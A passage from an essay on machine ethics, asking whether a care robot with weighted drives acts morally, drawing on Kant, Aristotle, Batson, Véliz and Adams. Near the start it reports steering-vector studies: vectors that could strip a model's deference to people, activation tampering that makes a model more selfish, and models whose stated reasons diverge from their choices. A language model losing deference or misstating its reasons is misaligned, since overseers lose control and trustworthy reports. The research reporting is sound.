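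Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found more side effects in another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They built an altruism vector from the model's altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. Adding the vector at a strength of 3 raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55 out of $100. Subtracting it worked less well, since gifts rose again beyond a strength of 2. This suggests that selfishness in this model is not simply the opposite of altruism. At high strengths in either direction, the reasons the model gave stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

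The model's words also changed more than its conduct. In a game about making amends for an earlier loss, another language model rated the answers for altruism. At a strength of 5, the ratings tripled, but the amount offered rose by only 50%. In a trust game after a betrayal, a vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but send less money, as it talked about rebuilding confidence in small steps. A care robot with this fault would speak more kindly to Ann but do less for her, and a designer who tested only its conversation would think it had improved.

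Steering may still allow finer control than a prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compared the two in a lottery game where agents chose between a safe and a risky option. Prompts had unpredictable, all-or-nothing effects, whereas moderate steering gradually moved the agents towards the risky option. The paper reports similar results for the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split and the other can reject it. Agents prompted to be altruistic accepted offers as low as 10 tokens, which may be selfless but would also make them easy to exploit.

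Finding a direction in a model's activity that tracks a trait is not enough to control the trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five traits of agent behaviour in a model with 35 billion parameters. Steering for any of the five mostly changed how independently the model acted. For one trait, the handling of risk, the direction accounted for about 80% of the variation in behaviour. Changing that direction had no effect on the behaviour, so an inspector would be wrong to treat it as a weight.

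The paper also warns that vectors used to make a model more independent for useful work could remove its deference to people. Similarly, anyone who can alter the activity of a care robot's language model can add Zhang and colleagues' vector to make the model more generous, or subtract it to make the model more selfish.

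## Whether acting from weighted drives is acting morally

Suppose the weights are right and stay right, so the care robot helps Ann and Ben whenever it should. Some philosophers would say the robot acts morally. Others would first ask why it helps, whether it feels anything, and whether it could give a reason for what it did.

### Duty and inclination

Kant, in *From Kant’s Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an English extract from his 1785 book, compares people who do the right thing from different motives. A shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because fair prices are good for business does what duty requires, but out of self-interest. A philanthropist helps people because he sympathises with them and enjoys making them happy. Kant calls such help proper and amiable but denies that it has moral worth. He treats sympathy like other inclinations,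 such as the love of honour, which deserves praise when it happens to lead to something useful.

Kant then imagines that the philanthropist's own sorrows destroy his sympathy. Kant holds that if the man still helps, from duty alone, his act has genuine moral worth for the first time.

An egoist robot that helps Ann because satisfied residents keep it in service resembles Kant's shopkeeper. A robot with affective coupling, whose drive includes Ann's deficit, resembles Kant's philanthropist. When its battery level is 5, its own needs outweigh Ann's, much as the philanthropist's sorrows keep him from feeling other people's. He can still help out of duty, but a robot that has only drives goes to recharge instead of helping Ann.

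The designer could add a filter that stops the robot from leaving anyone in danger. This would make its help more reliable, but would not give its actions moral worth in Kant's sense, which requires acting out of respect for a law that the agent itself understands.

It would also not be enough for the robot to choose as *Homo moralis* does, by considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Kant discusses a man in trouble who is tempted to make a promise he does not intend to keep. *Homo moralis* would refuse if it gave enough weight to how badly it would fare in a world where everyone made such promises. Kant regards that reasoning as prudence. He objects instead that if everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, so the man's principle would destroy itself.

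Better weights might make sympathy more reliable, but no adjustment could give the robot's acts moral worth in Kant's sense. His standard is not reliability, since he holds that a good will would keep its full value even if it achieved nothing. But his verdict concerns how much esteem the helper deserves, and Ann has good reason to want the help whether or not it has moral worth.

David Hume, by contrast, held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and that people also need sentiments or passions, as Véliz (2021) explains in *Moral zombies*. If Hume was right, some passion moves even the man who acts from duty, perhaps a love of doing what is right. Being moved by a drive would then not count against the robot, although it would still matter whether a drive is enough like a passion.

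Virtue ethicists hold that wanting the right things is part of being good. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, propose building machines on Aristotle's version of this view. Aristotle thought that people are born with the capacity for virtue and perfect it through habit. In a virtuous person, reason and desire agree, so she does the right thing without a struggle. By this standard, a philanthropist who enjoys helping is closer to the ideal than one who has to force himself to help.

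Emotions also help people notice what a situation requires. Berberich and Diepold give the example of an elderly woman who gets on a full bus. It is easy to work out that someone should offer her a seat, but a passenger has to notice her first. A feeling of care helps the passenger notice her sooner and pushes them to act. A drive for Ann's comfort could help the robot in both ways.

Other parts of Aristotle's account are harder to build. Each virtue is a mean between two extremes, as courage is between cowardice and foolhardiness, and where the mean lies depends on the situation. Good temper, for example, involves being angry with the right person, about the right thing and for the right length of time. A robot with a fixed set point for sternness might be too harsh with a confused resident and too mild with a visitor who was stealing from her. Finding the mean takes practical wisdom, which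 Berberich and Diepold think a machine can acquire only through experience. Weights that a designer chose in advance and never revised would therefore not amount to virtue.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to live well. Berberich and Diepold point out that *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a good life, means living successfully according to one's function, so a machine would not need to feel happy to achieve it. But Aristotle thought that a living being's function lies in its own nature, whereas a care robot gets its function from its designers, so it may only be able to work well, as a good clock does. Berberich and Diepold call a machine "moral" if people cannot tell its behaviour apart from a human's, much as AI researchers use "intelligent". They do not try to show that a machine could be truly moral.

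### Relieving one's own distress

Because a coupled robot acts to reduce its own drive, it invites the charge that it is really an egoist relieving its own distress.

The English bishop Joseph Butler answered a similar argument about people in sermons he published in 1726. Eating gives a hungry person pleasure because he already wanted food, so his desire for food cannot just be a desire for that pleasure. Likewise, someone who is relieved when a friend recovers must already have wanted the friend to recover. His relief results from getting what he wanted, so it does not show that relief was his aim.

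Butler's answer does not rule out that relief is sometimes the aim. Whether a machine aims at relief depends on what it calculates. A robot aims at relief if it works out which act will most reduce its own drive, and at Ann's condition if it works out which act will most improve her condition and multiplies the improvement by λ. The two kinds of robot behave identically as long as helping Ann is the only way to reduce the drive.

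Daniel Batson's escape experiments separated these motives in people. In one, published with colleagues in 1981, participants watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could volunteer to take her place. If they refused, some could escape easily because they would have to watch only two of the ten trials, while others would have to watch all ten. The researchers increased some participants' empathy by telling them that Elaine's values and interests were similar to their own. The table shows how many volunteered.

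| | Easy to escape | Hard to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most people with low empathy left if they could, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. Most people with high empathy helped in both conditions. Each group had only 11 people, however, and leaving the room may not end distress for someone who expects to keep thinking about Elaine. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tested whether this explained the helping by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need. People who felt strong empathy still helped.

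An equivalent test for a machine would let it reduce its drive without helping. Suppose Ann's deficit is 4 and the robot's drive is the square of the deficit it detects, so the drive is 16. Fetching her water would remove the deficit, with an effort penalty of 3. Leaving the room would stop the robot from detecting the deficit, with an effort penalty of 1.

| What the robot tries to reduce | Fetch water | Leave | Choice |
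|---|---|---|---|
| The reading of its own drive | 16 − 3 = 13 | 16 − 1 = 15 | Leave |
| The square of Ann's actual deficit | 16 − 3 = 13 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Fetch water |

If the door were locked, both robots would fetch the water. A tester should therefore compare how often a robot helps with the door locked and with it open. If it helps less often when the door is open, relief is probably part of its aim. To copy the 2009 experiment, the tester could also offer to delete the robot's record of Ann's distress.

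A robot could pass the test for the wrong reason. It might stay because it had never learned that leaving reduces the drive, so the tester should let it discover this first. It might also stay because earlier training had penalised leaving rooms. An inspector may also be able to check the robot's code, a check Batson had no equivalent for with people. But if a neural network makes the predictions, it may be hard to tell what they are about.

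A robot that helped people without vanity or self-interest would still not meet Kant's standard for moral worth. Kant describes a philanthropist who helps in this way and denies that his help has moral worth.

### Drives without feeling

Véliz thinks "drive" is a misleading word for a machine's goals. Human drives motivate people through a pull they feel, and the word suggests that a machine feels one too. She is responding to Stephen Omohundro, whose "basic drives" are aims, such as acquiring resources, that help an AI system achieve its other goals. A robot's need for charge, which rises and falls with the state of its battery, is more like hunger than those aims are. But if the robot feels nothing as its battery runs down, Véliz's objection still applies.

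Véliz's main argument uses an imaginary creature, the moral zombie, which behaves just like a moral person but has no experiences. Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but because it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so she thinks it treats the person's struggle as an instruction and not a reason. An agent need not have felt the same pain as the person it helps, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt something. Otherwise its values are only items on a list, perhaps ranked "according to a number that represents weightiness", which fairly describes λ.

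Turkia (2008), in *A computational model of affects*, uses the language of emotion without requiring experience. He defines an affect as a change in an agent's bodily state triggered by a particular kind of event. Fear is the state triggered by expecting a bad event. An agent that cannot observe its own states has affects but no emotions. If a second layer records these changes and the agent attends to the record, Turkia counts the result as a feeling. He argues that the quality of fear is just the representation of that bodily state. On this view, a robot that monitored its own urge to help Ann might feel concern for her. Véliz could reply that recording an urge is not the same as experiencing it. Testing the robot's behaviour would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what consciousness is.

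A functionalist about morality avoids the problem by holding that an agent is moral if it does what moral agents do. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor compares ethics to chess. A chess program can play well without being conscious because it receives the right information and processes it well. He suggests that a robot without empathy could similarly infer what people feel from a database of human needs and the signs of each.

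Véliz doubts that this would be good enough, because a program pursues stand-ins for what matters morally. If a designer tells a robot not to make people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate a child. The designer can add an exception for vaccines, but the next unusual case will need another. This is a serious problem for weighted drives, which depend on measurements of welfare. However, the problem is the accuracy of the measurements, and Véliz does not show that feeling pain is the only way to improve them.

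She is more concerned about blame. If people treat a robot as a moral agent, the people who designed it, bought it or should have supervised it may escape responsibility. Punishing the robot would achieve nothing, because locking up something that does not value freedom does not punish it. This is a good reason for courts and care homes not to treat robots as responsible. It is weaker evidence that a robot could not be a moral agent, since a belief can have harmful consequences and still be true.

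Véliz also argues that high intelligence does not make an agent moral, and cites psychopaths, who can report what other people consider wrong but feel no remorse. She accepts that psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, and concludes that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. A coupled robot is in some ways the reverse of a psychopath, because it has something that works like concern for others but presumably no feelings. Their example therefore does not show whether the robot lacks anything essential.

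Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That part of her case has dated, since language models now often change their answers when a user argues with them. But the zombie argument does not depend on this claim, because a zombie would also appear to respond to reasons.

The same disagreement affects how to classify ethical machines. An implicit agent, such as an autopilot, acts only in accordance with ethics. An explicit agent can find a reasonable solution when principles conflict, and Moor thinks it acts from ethics. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Moor recommends that designers aim for explicit agents. Véliz argues that explicit and full agents are the same, because nothing without sentience could recognise ethical problems and respond to them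 adequately.

A robot with weighted drives seems barely to count as an explicit ethical agent, since it need not reason about its weights. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) separate machines whose behaviour is ethically acceptable from machines capable of ethical reasoning, and judge that reasoning by the difficulty of the ethical problem the machine itself has to solve. They imagine a machine that estimates patients' blood sugar from video and offers insulin when the estimate reaches a set level. The machine solves a hard factual problem but a trivial ethical one. A robot that estimates how much Ann would gain from its help and multiplies the figure by λ is in much the same position, because the designer solved the ethical problem by choosing λ.

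Cave and colleagues contrast the insulin machine with a healthcare robot that uses examples to learn when protecting a patient's health should outweigh respect for her autonomy. A care robot that worked out its own weights this way would be closer to an explicit agent. It might also behave worse than one with well-chosen fixed weights, so more ethical reasoning does not guarantee better conduct.

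### Reasons and numbers

Moor suggests judging a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. This test is hard for an agent that chooses by comparing totals.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain what a justification would need. Metanormative theory studies concepts such as right, good and reason wherever people judge what one ought to do. Reasons explain why an act is right, help to justify it, and guide people deciding what to do. Most acts have several reasons for and against them. Smoking, for example, gives immediate pleasure but damages health. But a single reward function assigns one number to each action in a given state, so the action can be good or bad in only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that reasons of different kinds are just numbers that one can always add up.

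They use the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and then sees a child drowning. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which helps explain why the person feels the need to apologise to the friend afterwards.

Separate drives can represent an outweighed obligation quite well. Suppose the robot has promised to visit Ben at three o'clock, and Ann falls just before then. The urge to help Ann is 60 and the urge to keep the promise is 10, so the robot goes to Ann. It can report both urges to explain why it helped Ann instead of visiting Ben. Once Ann is comfortable, the urge to keep the promise is still 10, which gives the robot a motive to visit Ben and apologise. If training had given the robot only a combined reward of 50 for helping Ann, it could not recover the promise from that number.

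However, the robot's report does not fully justify the choice. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish the question of why an act is right overall from that of why a particular fact counts as a reason. One can answer the first by pointing to the facts that favour the act, but the second requires a moral theory. A utilitarian might say that Ann's fall matters because she is suffering, and a Kantian might appeal to her dignity. If asked why her fall counted at all, the robot could only cite a base weight. The designer would have to supply the rest of the justification, or add a component that could reason about moral theories.

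Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss recent work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which an agent has a separate reward for each of several ranked values. This design allows for different kinds of reasons, but the fixed ranking gives them the same relative importance in every situation. If safety always ranks above promises, the robot will rightly break its promise to Ben when Ann falls, but it will also break it in order to straighten a rug that Ann has a tiny chance of tripping over.

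Weighted drives avoid this mistake because an urge depends on the size of the deficit. If the urge to straighten the rug is only 2, the robot visits Ben as promised. But a reason's importance can also depend on other things. Suppose Ben got the robot to promise the visit by threatening to damage it. Most people would think such a promise counts for little, yet the urge to keep it is still 10. Or suppose Ben enjoys seeing Ann humiliated. With any positive λ, the formula counts his enjoyment in favour of humiliating her. The designer could make the weights depend on the context, for example by setting a promise's weight to zero if someone obtained it by a threat. Much of the moral judgement would then be in the rules for adjusting the weights.

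A single score can also blur morality and self-interest, which are separate standards. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise an experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues taught a Pac-Man agent not to eat ghosts. The rewards behind the supposedly ethical policy mixed penalties for eating ghosts with rewards for playing well, so there was no separate standard by which to call the agent's behaviour moral. A score of own welfare + 0.5 × others' welfare has the same fault. If λ, the weight on others' welfare, is 1, a utilitarian can defend the score, because utilitarianism also gives moral weight to the agent's own welfare. At other values, the designer could keep a second score for the moral standard alone and check when the robot departs from it.

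Turkia's model removes the distinction. It defines a norm as the utility an agent has learned to expect from an action, and motivation as the expected utility of an action, so that "motivation and norm are thus synonymous". Other people influence the norm by threatening or harming the agent when it harms them. Suppose taking Ben's chocolate is worth 5 to an agent, but his complaint would bring a penalty of 8. The total is −3, so the norm is not to take the chocolate. If a stroke leaves Ben unable to complain, the total is 5 and the norm is to take it.

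This may be a reasonable model of how some people learn to behave, but it gives no way to criticise what they learn. If the robot recharges while Ann waits, its strongest motivation is to recharge, so by definition it has followed its norm. Turkia lets a modeller represent the agent's own rewards separately from the effects of other people's reactions, which can show an inner conflict. Even then, the reactions count only because they affect the agent. People can say that the robot did wrong only if they have a standard that does not change with its urges.

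### Useful motives and wrong acts

Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, gives a utilitarian designer reason to doubt that the best weights are those that make the robot choose the most useful act every time. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its usefulness. Motive utilitarianism, the theory Adams examines, applies the same test to motives, so that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that having it is more useful.

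In his example, an art lover called Jack visits Chartres cathedral for the first time. He planned to spend the morning there but stays all day, so he will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark and have trouble finding a room. He studies the carvings on the choir screen, though he enjoys them less than the rest and will not remember them well. Jack knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them, so act utilitarianism counts his staying as wrong. But he would have skipped them only if he had cared more about maximising utility than about seeing everything, and in that case he would probably have enjoyed the whole visit much less.

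Suppose an enthusiastic Jack gains 100 units of utility from the visit but loses 15 by staying too long, while a more calculating Jack gains 60 and leaves on time. Enthusiasm is the better motive, with a net gain of 85 rather than 60, although it leads him to do things that are wrong by act-utilitarian standards.

One objection is that Jack could keep his enthusiasm and care even more about utility. Adams replies that anxiously trying to maximize utility tends to spoil people's enjoyment. Wanting each thing exactly in proportion to its usefulness would not help Jack, because a stronger desire to leave early would distract him just as much.

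A robot does not enjoy its visits, so this reply does not carry over directly, but the robot's weights can affect people who know about them. Suppose it makes ten visits a day. If it is impartial, it leaves as soon as someone else needs it slightly more, so the residents cannot relax and each visit is worth 5. If it gives extra weight to the person it is with, each visit is worth 8, but once a day it stays when it should have left, which loses 12. The loyal robot therefore produces 80 − 12 = 68 a day and the impartial one 50, so loyalty is better overall even though it leads to a wrong act every day. This benefit comes from the residents' confidence that the robot will stay, so it would not justify staying when the robot could leave without anyone finding out.

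The designer should therefore compare whole sets of weights by their results over a long period, including their effects on people who know what the weights are. A tester who checked each act separately would find the loyal robot's daily mistake, and might change its weights to prevent it, which would make the residents worse off. But a designer should not excuse a bad act just by claiming that the weights are useful overall. If loyalty made each visit worth only 6, for example, the loyal robot would produce 60 − 12 = 48 a day, and the impartial one would be better.

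Another question is whose act is wrong when the loyal robot stays too long. Adams considers a similar question by supposing that Jack was once too conscientious and took a course in capriciousness to cure himself. An act utilitarian might argue that Jack's staying at the choir screen is just part of his earlier, right decision to take the course. In the same way, nobody says that a person who jumps from a building to escape a fire was right to jump but wrong to hit the ground. Adams answers that the jumper can no longer avoid the ground, whereas Jack can still leave the choir screen if he wants to, so staying is a new choice.

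The robot resembles Jack in that it could also leave Ann if its weights favoured Ben. But a robot that only adds up its drives cannot ask itself, as Jack can, whether it ought to want something else. If it stays with Ann too long, moral judgement should fall on the designer's choice of weights.
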